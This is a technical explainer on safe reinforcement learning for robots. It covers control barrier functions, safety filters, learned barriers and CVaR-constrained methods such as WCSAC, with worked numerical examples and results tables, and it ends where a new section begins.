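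A robot is at position x on a line, with a wall at x = 10. If h = 10 − x and η = 0.2, a step towards the wall can be at most 0.2h long. From x = 0, the longest permitted steps are 2, then 1.6, then 1.28. After ten such steps the robot is at x = 8.93, and further steps bring it closer to the wall but never reach it.

The proof is short:

1. The robot starts in the safe set, so h(s₀) ≥ 0.
2. After one step, h(s₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(s₀), which is also non-negative.
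3. Repeating this gives h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(s₀) ≥ 0 at every later step.

Control engineers call this property *forward invariance*. The barrier inequality holds along each individual run, whereas the Lyapunov proof for cost budgets repeatedly applies an inequality between averages. The guarantee also holds for any policy whose actions satisfy the barrier condition, even if that policy performs the task badly.

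### The smallest change to a proposed action

A filter between the policy and the motors can enforce the condition. The policy proposes an action a_π, and the filter solves

> minimise ‖a − a_π‖² subject to h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s).

If h is linear in the state and the next state is linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every step. The second condition means s′ = f(s) + g(s)a, where f describes how the robot moves without any input and g describes the effect of each control.

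Suppose the robot can also move sideways. It is 5 units from the wall, and its proposed step is 1.5 towards the wall and 0.4 along it. The condition allows at most 1.0 towards the wall, so the filter changes the step to (1.0, 0.4). The filter would leave a proposed step of (0.8, 0.4) unchanged.

With a single constraint, the program has an explicit solution, which moves the proposal along the gradient of the constraint until the constraint just holds. The geometry is the same as in the action projection of Chow and colleagues, with h in place of the cost critic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, build this formula into the last layer of the policy network, so that training does not have to differentiate through a numerical solver. They first merge several constraints into one function,

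> h = −(1/k) ln(e^(−k h₁) + e^(−k h₂) + …),

which never exceeds the smallest of the individual values. If two walls are each 0.5 away and k = 10, the merged value is 0.43, so the robot gives up a little space in exchange for speed. The formula ignores limits on the motors, however, and can therefore return an action that the robot is unable to carry out.

### Training an agent behind a filter

Putting a filter after an ordinary agent keeps the robot safe but can disrupt learning. Suppose the agent proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers around it. The next update should start from the safe manoeuvre the robot performed, but an ordinary algorithm starts from the proposal. Cheng and colleagues therefore add all past corrections to the agent's next proposal. A second neural network approximates the sum of these corrections, so the algorithm doesn't have to store every earlier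 policy. Errors in that network cannot make the robot unsafe because the filter still acts last.

The first test of the method, RL-CBF, used a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's model overstated the mass and length by 40 per cent, and a learned correction compensated for the errors. The pendulum never left the safe range during training, and by the end the filter no longer had to intervene. In a second test, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep 2 metres from its neighbours. There were no violations with the filter, while almost all trials without it had collisions. One of the filtered agents stayed safe even though it never learned to drive well.

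Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, also apply the filter during training, since a policy trained without it cannot learn to account for it. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on a simulated four-rotor drone. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe, but the drone followed its path 41 to 45 per cent less accurately than when it had trained with the filter. When the drone trained with the filter and then flew without it, every episode was unsafe because the policy had come to depend on the filter.

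### What the designer has to know

The guarantee depends on three things: the dynamics, a valid h, and a permitted action in every safe state.

An error in the dynamics is enough to break it. Suppose an unmodelled force pushes the robot 0.3 towards the wall at each step, and the robot starts from h = 0.5:

1. It takes the longest permitted step, 0.1, and the force adds 0.3. Now h = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.
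2. It takes a step of 0.02, and the force again adds 0.3. Now h = 0.1 − 0.32 = −0.22.

The robot has crossed the wall in two steps while following the rule both times. If the wall were only a line on the floor, the rule would then make the robot back up by 0.2 times its distance past the line. The robot would settle at most 1.5 units beyond the line, where backing up by 0.3 cancels the push. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that if the condition fails by at most ε at each step, h stays above −ε/η, which here is −0.3/0.2 = −1.5.

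Subtracting the largest possible push from the permitted step restores the original guarantee. The limit becomes 0.2h − 0.3, so at h = 0.5 the robot must back away by 0.2. But if the push never comes, the robot stops 1.5 units short of the wall unnecessarily. To avoid this, RL-CBF estimates the unmodelled part of the motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for each state. The filter uses the worst value within a chosen number of standard deviations, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate.

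Cheng and colleagues give two standard deviations as an example, for 95 per cent confidence, and state that the robot stays safe with the same probability. But an interval that has 95 per cent coverage in one state has lower coverage over a whole episode. If the errors at 200 steps were independent, all of them would fall inside their intervals in fewer than one episode in 10,000. Errors in neighbouring states are usually similar, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but a guarantee for the whole episode still needs a wider interval.

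The barrier function h must also account for momentum. A robot travelling at 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second each second, needs 8 metres to stop. If it is 5 metres from a wall, it will crash even though its distance from the wall is still positive. A valid h would subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) does something similar for one of its robots by enlarging obstacles in proportion to the square of the approach speed. Cheng and colleagues assume that someone supplies a valid h, and acknowledge that computing one is difficult. When no action satisfies the condition, their program allows a shortfall at a very high penalty, which leaves only the weaker guarantee.

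### A backup policy that always provides a permitted action

Yun and colleagues use simulation to define the safe set, so they don't have to write down h for the whole state space. They start with a small region around a resting state and a simple controller that provably keeps the robot inside it. They then train a *backup policy* to return to that region quickly without passing through unsafe states. A state belongs to the safe set if a simulation of the backup policy gets the robot back to the region within a fixed time. The filter always has a permitted action, because the robot can follow the backup policy. The learned part of that policy needs no separate proof, because the simulation checks it at every step.

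The tests of PS2-RL used a unicycle-like vehicle in a lane and a quadrotor under a 3-metre ceiling. The reward was for following a path designed to leave the safe set. Each figure covers ten trained policies with 1,000 episodes each, and the error is the typical distance from the path.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
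|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Conventional CBF filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| SAC with a large fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC with a multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

CPO and the multiplier method have low safety rates partly because they limit average cost, while the table counts any violation. A large penalty was almost as safe as the filters but gave no guarantee. PS2-RL's advantage over the conventional filter is accuracy, which comes from a larger safe set. The quadrotor could recover from 84 per cent of relevant states with a trained backup policy, compared with 60 per cent with a hand-designed one. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known and have no random disturbances.

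### Lyapunov functions that certify stability

A CBF keeps the robot inside a set but doesn't move it toward a target. In control theory, Lyapunov functions certify stability, meaning that the robot settles at a target. Such a function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the robot moves. For a target at x = 5, it could be (x − 5)². Chow and colleagues instead use Lyapunov functions for cost budgets, which have no target state.

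Stability can also imply safety. A robot that keeps lowering its Lyapunov function can never reach a state with a higher value than its starting state. If all states at or below that value are safe, the robot stays safe. Yun and colleagues construct the small region around the resting state this way.

Kushwaha and Biron trace the use of these functions in reinforcement learning to Perkins and Barto, who designed several controllers with a Lyapunov function and let the agent learn only when to switch between them. The guarantee holds no matter how the agent switches. Cheng and colleagues object that switching between fixed controllers restricts exploration too much. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) instead used a model of the dynamics to certify stability while the agent learned. The Lyapunov barrier actor-critic of Du, Han and colleagues (2023) combines a stability condition and a safety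 condition in one function and learns without a model. But without a model, the agent can check these conditions only on data it has collected, and Kaypak and colleagues note that model-free methods often need more data.

### When a cost limit keeps the robot in a safe set

Suppose every step past the wall has a cost of 1 and the limit on average cost is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy that spends 25 steps past the wall in every episode meets the limit. So does a policy that is safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all of the fortieth past the wall. A policy that never leaves the safe set has no cost and meets any limit, but it may earn less reward. If the short route in the two-route example is unsafe, the best reward falls from 8.5 to 6.

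A small enough limit on average cost does bound the fraction of episodes with a violation. Any such episode has a cost of at least 1, so a limit of 0.05 allows violations in at most one episode in 20. With a limit of 1 or more, every episode could have a violation. Discounting removes the bound even for small limits. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds 0.0066 to the discounted cost, so every episode could have one and still meet a limit of 0.05.

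With a limit of exactly zero, the two requirements agree, because costs are never negative and so an average of zero means that the cost is zero with probability 1. The agreement holds only if every unsafe state has a positive cost, and only for the true average, not an estimate. If 3 per cent of episodes had violations, a test of 100 episodes would still find none about one time in 20.

However, a zero limit disables several methods from earlier sections. A Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. The logarithmic barrier is undefined for every policy. The Lyapunov rule still works, but it has no slack to divide, so it restricts the robot to a safe set of states from which the baseline would incur no further cost. The baseline then has the same role as the backup policy in PS2-RL.

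### Learning the barrier from data

A robot in an unfamiliar building has neither a reliable model nor a valid barrier function h. Methods in several papers from 2026 learn both, or replace one with an estimate, so their provable guarantees are weaker.

PECTS, the algorithm of Kaypak and colleagues, learns the dynamics with an ensemble of neural networks and learns h with another network. A laser scanner labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. At each step, PECTS samples many action sequences, discards those that violate the barrier condition in the learned model, and carries out the first action of the best remaining one.

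Because the motion is random, the condition requires the expected value of h after a step to be at least 0.95 times its present value. Suppose h is 0.5 now, and becomes 0.6 with probability 0.95 and −0.9 otherwise. Its expected value is then 0.525, which meets the condition, but the robot still leaves the safe set one time in 20. Bounding the probability of leaving therefore also requires limits on how much h varies and how far it can drop in one step.

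Kaypak and colleagues computed two such bounds for a simulated car. An existing theorem, which uses a limit on the variance of h and the largest possible drop in one step, gave a bound close to 1 throughout the episode, so it guaranteed almost nothing. Their new bound keeps the limit on the variance, but instead of the largest possible drop it uses the fact that large random disturbances are rare. The new bound was close to 0 over 25 steps, which is half a second of driving, but rose near the walls over 40 and 50 steps. It rose partly because the condition lets h shrink by 5 per cent a step, to 28 per cent of its initial value after 25 steps and 8 per cent after 50. The calculation used the true distribution of the disturbances, which the agent does not know.

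Errors in the learned model weaken the result further. The condition holds for the real robot only if the learned model satisfies it with a margin of at least

> L × (error in the predicted mean + error in the predicted spread),

where L limits how fast h can change between neighbouring states. Kaypak and colleagues fix L through the design of the network, but the two errors are unknown. Training encourages a margin without ensuring that it is large enough.

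The tests give stronger evidence than the theorem. PECTS had no violations in 1,000 test episodes on each of six combinations of robot and task. The share of safe episodes ranged from 84.8 to 100 per cent for PPO with a multiplier and from 94.7 to 100 per cent for CPO. These figures are for trained policies; early in training, PECTS sometimes found no permitted sequence and switched to a recovery mode that ignored reward.

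### A bound on the probability of an unsafe episode

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a barrier B with the opposite sign, low at the start and high in unsafe states. If B grows by at most a fixed amount per step on average, then over T steps

With a barrier function B, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (B at the start + growth per step × T) / (lowest B in any unsafe state).

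Suppose the barrier function B is 0.1 at the start and at least 1 in unsafe states, and its expected value grows by at most 0.001 per step. Over 200 steps, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.3, so at least 70 per cent of episodes are expected to stay safe. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1.1, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

A limit on average cost can express this requirement if the state includes a bit that records whether the robot has already been in danger. Chow and colleagues add such a bit, which lets them write the probability of ever being in danger as an average cost. Majumdar and colleagues say that a limit on average cost cannot express the requirement, which is true only without the added bit. A barrier can certify the probability, while an ordinary cost critic only estimates it.

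KBSE estimates the growth of the barrier function B from stored data with kernel methods, which predict the outcome in a new state from outcomes in similar states. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data. When the barrier indicates danger, KBSE replaces the action with the nearest one that a local linear model predicts to be safe.

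| Task | Certified probability of a safe episode | Training violations | Test cost: KBSE | Test cost: SAC with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.643 | 4,211 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Mountain car | 0.572 | 342 | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.972 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper | 0.958 | 5,250 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker | 0.915 | 7,289 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Ant | 0.729 | 105,113 | 0 | 411.8 |
| Humanoid | 0.872 | 923 | 0 | 0 |

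KBSE did well on the larger robots, but its certificates provide little information about safety during learning. Majumdar and colleagues report that violations became much rarer late in training, but on the pendulum and the mountain car the rate was nearly constant, with 90 per cent of violations occurring in about the first 82 per cent of training.

The certified probabilities also need checking. The theorem requires every state to have some action that keeps the growth of B within the bound, so the growth should be calculated from the best action in the worst state. The printed formula instead uses the worst action in the best state, which can understate the growth and so overstate the probability of safety. Even with the correct formula, the theorem shows only that a suitable action exists, and the learned policy may not choose it.

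### Correcting actions under uncertainty

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the quadratic program of RL-CBF but replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which can handle robots with more joints. The networks are trained on a million stored transitions before the agent starts to explore. The filter accounts for the predicted uncertainty, and when no action satisfies the barrier condition, it permits an action that falls short of it.

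CAPSULE had some violations on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks with Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, but fewer than three methods that limit average cost, and its rewards were broadly comparable. Narava and colleagues set the other methods' cost limit to zero so that all the methods had the same aim. That is fairer than a limit of 25, but it also means that the multiplier in Lagrangian methods can never fall.

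Two details of the published formulas weaken the safety margin. The uncertainty is the average noise that the networks predict and leaves out how much their predictions disagree, which SOOPER relies on. The filter also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. For a speed limit, this is the wrong direction, because lowering the predicted speed makes the state look safer. RL-CBF avoids this by subtracting the margin from h.

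### A barrier on the remaining budget

A learned barrier can also enforce an ordinary cost limit. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) defines the barrier as the unused part of the episode's cost limit minus an action's predicted future cost, using the highest prediction from several cost critics. Actions with a negative barrier value become less likely but remain possible. The method is for agents that adapt to a new task from recent experience, without further training.

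Kwon and colleagues prove that this margin falls in one step by no more than the combined errors of the critic and the learned dynamics, but they state that this does not certify the safety of the whole system. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the barrier lowered the average cost per episode from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the return by 31 per cent. With HalfCheetah, it lowered the cost by 81 per cent but also lowered the return by 39 per cent. The average cost exceeded the limit only when the limit was close to zero, where even a small prediction error can cause a violation. An average-cost requirement is also most similar to a requirement to stay within a safe set when the limit is near zero.

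## What does a CVaR limit require, and how can an agent learn to meet it?

A CVaR limit requires the worst fraction α of episodes to cost no more than d on average. It lies between a limit on average cost, which allows some very bad episodes, and a rule against ever entering an unsafe state, which allows none. At α = 1, the limit applies to the mean cost of all episodes. As α shrinks towards 0, it approaches a limit on the single worst episode.

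### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes, of which 95 have a cost of 10 and 5 have a cost of 40. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the ten episodes with the highest costs. Five of these cost 40 and five cost 10, so CVaR is 25. *Value at risk* (VaR) at the same level is the smallest cost that at least 90 per cent of episodes do not exceed, which is 10. If the five bad episodes cost 400 each, VaR is still 10, but CVaR rises to 205.

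A VaR limit of d means that at most a fraction α of episodes may cost more than d. Engineers call this a *chance constraint*. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, recommend it for tasks with a well-defined failure, such as a collision. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, observe that an investment portfolio with low CVaR necessarily has low VaR too. The same is true of episode costs:

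1. Suppose a fraction α or more of the episodes cost more than d.
2. Then every episode in the worst fraction α costs more than d.
3. Their average is therefore above d, and the policy breaks the CVaR limit.

So a policy that meets the CVaR limit has less than a fraction α of its episodes over d. A policy can meet a VaR limit and still break a CVaR limit set at the same value, as the policy with five episodes at 400 does when the limit is 25. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that people in finance often use CVaR as a conservative bound on VaR that is easier to work with.

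A CVaR limit also restricts how many episodes can have very high costs. If costs are never negative, the share of episodes with a cost of k or more, for any k above d, is at most αd/k. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, at most 2.5 per cent of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. A limit of 25 on the mean would allow up to 25 per cent, and a VaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 would allow up to 10 per cent.

Papers define α differently. Here it is the fraction of episodes in the tail, as in *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021). *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the same convention but writes ε instead of α. For Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, α is the fraction of episodes outside the tail, so their α = 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, and *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement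 Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) also use α this way. A paper's formula is a safer guide to its convention than its wording. For example, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define CVaR with a formula for the worst 1 − α of losses, but just below it they describe CVaR as the average of the worst α.

### The two-step problem

Yang, Simão and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a mean limit with a problem whose episodes have two steps. In each step, the agent either moves, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays, which gives neither. The cost limit is 1.95, so an episode exceeds it only if the agent moves twice.

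The example policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step. Its mean cost is 1.8, which meets the limit. But it moves twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 81 per cent of episodes have a cost above 1.95.

They call this policy approximately optimal under the mean limit, but an agent can earn more. Reward equals cost in this problem, so the highest expected reward the limit permits is 1.95. The agent earns it by always moving in the first step and moving in the second with probability 0.95, so its cost exceeds the limit in 95 per cent of episodes. No policy with the same expected reward exceeds the limit less often, because the expected number of moves is the probability of at least one move plus the probability of two. The first probability is at most 1, so the second must be at least 0.95.

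Now apply the limit of 1.95 to CVaR at α = 0.5. Let the agent always move in the first step, and let q be its probability of moving in the second. As long as q is below 0.5, the worst half of the episodes consists of a share q that cost 2 and a share 0.5 − q that cost 1. Their average is

> [2q + (0.5 − q)] / 0.5 = 1 + 2q.

Setting this to 1.95 gives q = 0.475. The reward is 1.475, and 47.5 per cent of episodes exceed the limit. For any α, the same calculation gives q = 0.95α and a reward of 1 + 0.95α.

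| Requirement | Probability of a second move | Reward | Episodes over 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 1.95 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 95% |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 at most 1.95 | 0.475 | 1.475 | 47.5% |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 at most 1.95 | 0.095 | 1.095 | 9.5% |
| Every episode at most 1.95 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Yang, Simão and colleagues use a common definition of CVaR, the mean of all costs at or above VaR. This definition is correct when costs vary continuously, but it gives the wrong value in this problem. For the best policy at α = 0.5, VaR is 1 and every episode costs at least 1, so the definition averages all episodes and gives 1.475 instead of 1.95.

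### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev handles both continuous and discrete costs. With C for the total cost of an episode, it is

> CVaR = minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α }.

The number ν is a threshold, and max(0, C − ν) is the *excess*, the part of the cost above ν. Raising ν slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of episodes with cost above ν, divided by α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost above ν, and the minimum is at VaR. For the two-step policy with q = 0.475, the expression is 2.95 at ν = 0, 1.95 at ν = 1 and 2 at ν = 2. The smallest value, 1.95, is the correct CVaR.

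A wrong threshold can only make the value too high, so an agent doesn't need to know VaR exactly. A policy meets the CVaR limit if the expression is at most d for some threshold ν. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use this to search for the policy and the threshold together.

### Why CVaR has no simple Bellman recursion

An ordinary cost critic learns from the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the expected future cost in one state is the cost there plus the average expected future cost in the next state. This works because an average of averages is the overall average, which is called the tower property. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that most risk measures like CVaR lack this property.

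CVaR in the next states is not enough to work out CVaR now, as an example at α = 0.5 shows. The robot goes to state A or state B with equal probability, at no cost. From A, the rest of the episode always costs 20. From B, it costs 40 one time in four and otherwise nothing. CVaR is 20 in both states. Over all episodes, 12.5 per cent cost 40 and 50 per cent cost 20. The worst half consists of all the episodes that cost 40 and enough of those that cost 20 to fill the remaining 37.5 per cent, so its average, the overall CVaR, is 25. If B also always cost 20, CVaR in both states would still be 20, but the overall CVaR would fall to 20.

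The best action can also depend on the cost so far. Suppose the threshold ν is 20 and the robot has one decision left. A detour always costs 5. A shortcut costs 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The table gives the expected excess over ν at the end of the episode.

| Cost so far | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 |

With a cost of 10 so far, the detour is better because it keeps the total below the threshold. With a cost of 20, the total can no longer stay below it, so the shortcut is better because its average cost is lower. A policy that depends only on the robot's position cannot make both choices correctly.

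### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

The policy does not need to remember everything that has happened. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott with showing in 2011 that the present state and the accumulated cost are enough. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues apply this idea to CVaR limits. They add a number z to the state, which is the part of the threshold that the agent has not yet used. It starts at ν, and after a step with cost c it becomes

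> (z − c) / γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remainder in the discounted units of the next step. With ν = 2.5 and γ = 0.99, a first step that costs 1 leaves 1.5 / 0.99, or about 1.52. A negative z means the accumulated cost has passed the threshold.

The expected excess W now satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation:

> W(s, z) = γ E[W(s′, (z − c) / γ)], with W = max(0, −z) at the end of the episode.

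The average covers the policy's actions and the next states. At the initial state s₀, ν + W(s₀, ν)/α is the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed threshold ν and Lagrange multiplier λ, standard reinforcement learning can therefore handle the problem by penalizing the excess at the end of each episode.

The simplest algorithm from Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues repeats four steps:

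1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Raise ν if more than a fraction α of the episodes cost at least ν, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Change the policy to improve its main objective and reduce the average excess over ν, with weight λ/α on the excess.
4. Raise λ if ν plus the average excess divided by α is above d, and lower it otherwise.

The step sizes make ν change fastest and λ slowest. With these step sizes and some technical assumptions, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues prove that the policies converge to a locally optimal one, which may be worse than the best policy overall. They also state that at least one best policy never chooses actions at random. The two-step problem is a counterexample, because the best non-random policy that meets the limit earns 1, while a random policy that also meets it earns 1.475.

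### The price of the larger state

The algorithm needs a lot of data because only episodes over the threshold help it reduce cost. With a tail of 5 per cent, about 19 episodes in 20 contribute nothing to the cost-reducing part of the update. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used 500,000 sample episodes for a problem with at most 20 steps, in which a buyer decides when to accept a fluctuating price.

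The penalty also comes only at the end, so the agent has little information about which earlier action caused it. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes this sparse signal as a practical difficulty, which researchers have handled by capping rewards or designing a special training schedule for risk. Its method instead spreads the signal over the episode.

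Exact planning takes a lot of computation because z is continuous and has no natural bounds. A popular alternative from 2015 tracks the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues proved that this alternative can return a suboptimal policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. CVaR can be calculated as if an opponent decided how much of the bad tail falls in each next state. A real agent must commit to a policy before the opponent chooses, but the 2015 algorithm lets the agent respond differently to each choice, so its estimate of CVaR can be too optimistic. Adding accumulated cost or reward to the state does not cause this error.

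Godbout and Durand (2025) examine this failure further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They construct a problem in which no single policy that depends on the state and the current risk level is optimal for every initial risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) avoid the larger state in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* by applying CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes. For a fixed threshold, their problem is an ordinary CMDP with altered rewards. They prove that their Lagrangian version is equivalent to the original problem under certain conditions. They object that Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show no meaningful link between the Lagrangian and original problems. This objection is a little harsh, because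 the earlier work links local solutions of its Lagrangian problem to locally optimal policies.

The per-step measure is also a different requirement. If each step costs 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym, and a share r of steps is unsafe, the per-step CVaR is r/α, up to a maximum of 1. A limit of 0.25 at α = 0.1 is therefore equivalent to limiting the average cost per step to 0.025. It allows 2.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe, however those steps are spread over episodes.

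### Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, step by step

WCSAC (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic) keeps the original state and estimates how widely future cost varies. It starts from soft actor-critic (SAC) with a Lagrange multiplier and replaces the mean cost in the penalty with CVaR. To calculate CVaR, it uses a distributional critic with one neural network for the mean and another for the variance. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov had used such a critic for reward in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which trained simulated cars, because estimating CVaR from samples at every update would have taken too much computation.

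WCSAC repeats these steps:

1. Act with the current policy and store each transition, including its reward and cost, in a replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch from the buffer and train the mean critic Q_C towards c + γQ_C(s′, a′), where a′ is the current policy's choice in the next state.
3. Train the variance critic V_C towards (c + γQ_C(s′, a′))² − Q_C(s, a)² + γ²V_C(s′, a′).
4. Combine the two into an estimate of CVaR, Γ(s, a).
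5. Update the policy to increase Q_R − λΓ, where Q_R is the reward critic, plus a bonus for random behaviour.
6. Raise λ if the average Γ in the batch is above d, and lower it if the average is below d.

The target in step 3 averages to the variance of future cost. This equals γ² times the sum of the average variance after the next step and the variance between the mean costs that could follow. Suppose the robot is equally likely to find a clear path, with a mean cost of 10 and a variance of 4, or a blocked one, with a mean of 30 and a variance of 16. Without discounting, the average variance is 10 and the variance between the means is 100, so most of the total of 110 comes from not knowing which path the robot will find.

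For step 4, WCSAC assumes that future cost follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. CVaR is then

> Γ(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) + k × √V_C(s, a), with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α.

Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1 − α, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that value. CVaR is therefore the mean plus k standard deviations, and k grows as α shrinks. The example policy has a mean cost of 20, a standard deviation of 10 and a limit of 25. The last column shows how much λ changes in one update with a step size of 0.01.

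| α | k | CVaR | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 22.0 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 28.0 | +0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 37.5 | +0.13 |

The mean is under the limit, so an ordinary Lagrangian method would reduce the penalty on cost. WCSAC would increase the penalty at α = 0.5, and increase it faster at α = 0.1. To meet the limit at α = 0.1, the policy could lower its mean to about 7.5 with the same standard deviation, or lower its standard deviation to about 2.8 with the same mean. Lowering only the standard deviation would bring no benefit under a mean limit.

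Tang and colleagues give a different formula, with φ(α)/Φ(α) in place of k. At α = 0.1, this gives 0.74 instead of 1.75, so their formula understates the risk. The WCSAC formula is correct if costs follow a bell curve, but real costs may have a heavier tail. A later version of WCSAC can estimate the quantiles of cost instead.

The recursions for the mean and variance are valid for any fixed policy, so WCSAC does not need a recursion for CVaR. But its policy does not depend on the cost so far. In the example with the detour, the worst tenth of outcomes has a cost of 20 for the shortcut and 5 for the detour. An agent that compares only future CVaR always takes the detour, even when it has already incurred a cost of 20 and the shortcut has the lower expected excess.

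### Where in the episode WCSAC applies the limit

A limit on the cost of an episode applies to the total from the start. WCSAC instead defines a policy as safe if Γ is at most d at every step. Its multiplier update differs from both, comparing d with the average of Γ over states from the replay buffer, most of which come from the middle of an episode. In the journal version, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge substituting these states for initial ones. They consider this valid if discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because each state then resembles the start of an episode, and report that it also works well in practice when neither condition holds.

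In a short episode, the substitution can hide a violation. Suppose the agent in the two-step problem always moves. The future cost is 2 at the first step and 1 at the second, so the average over stored steps is 1.5. This is below 1.95, so λ would fall even though every episode exceeds the limit. In other tasks, the update could be too strict, for example if the buffer contains many states near hazards.

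When starting positions vary, even checking CVaR from every start does not ensure that it stays within the limit over all episodes. Suppose states A and B from the example are the possible starting layouts and the limit is 20. CVaR is 20 in each layout but 25 over all episodes. This cannot happen with a mean limit, because the overall mean never exceeds the highest layout mean.

Discounting makes mid-episode states more like the start but changes how large the tail is compared with the mean. Suppose each of 1,000 steps is unsafe with probability 0.025, independently of the others. The undiscounted total has a mean of 25, and the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about 33.7 at α = 0.1, which is 1.35 times the mean. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total has a mean of 2.5 and a CVaR of about 4.4, which is 1.78 times the mean. Dividing the limit by ten to match the change in the mean would therefore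 make the CVaR limit much stricter than intended. The robot navigation paper from 2026 defines its limit on the undiscounted cost of an episode and uses discounted cost only to train the critic.

### Unsafe episodes and training violations

A CVaR limit allows individual episodes to exceed d. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, one episode in 100 can cost 250 if the other 99 cost nothing. In the 2021 tests, some episodes under WCSAC's final policies exceeded the limit even at α = 0.1. Ruling out such episodes requires limiting the highest possible cost or restricting the agent's actions, for example with a control barrier function and a valid model.

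A CVaR limit also does not make learning safe. WCSAC has the same lag as other Lagrangian methods, and Yang, Simão and colleagues accept that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly meet the limit while exploring. The proof by Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues shows what the policies converge to after infinitely many updates, but does not bound the cost before then.

CPPO, the algorithm from Ying and colleagues, combines the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with PPO. It limits how low the worst rewards can be, without using a separate cost signal. It adjusts that limit during training according to the latest rewards, so it does not hold training policies to a limit chosen in advance.

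Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, bounds violations during training by extending CPO's restriction on policy updates and its worst-case bound to a VaR limit. The bound still allows some violation after each update, and the VaR limit controls how many episodes have a cost above d but not how large the cost is in those episodes.

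## How well can an agent estimate its rare, costly episodes?

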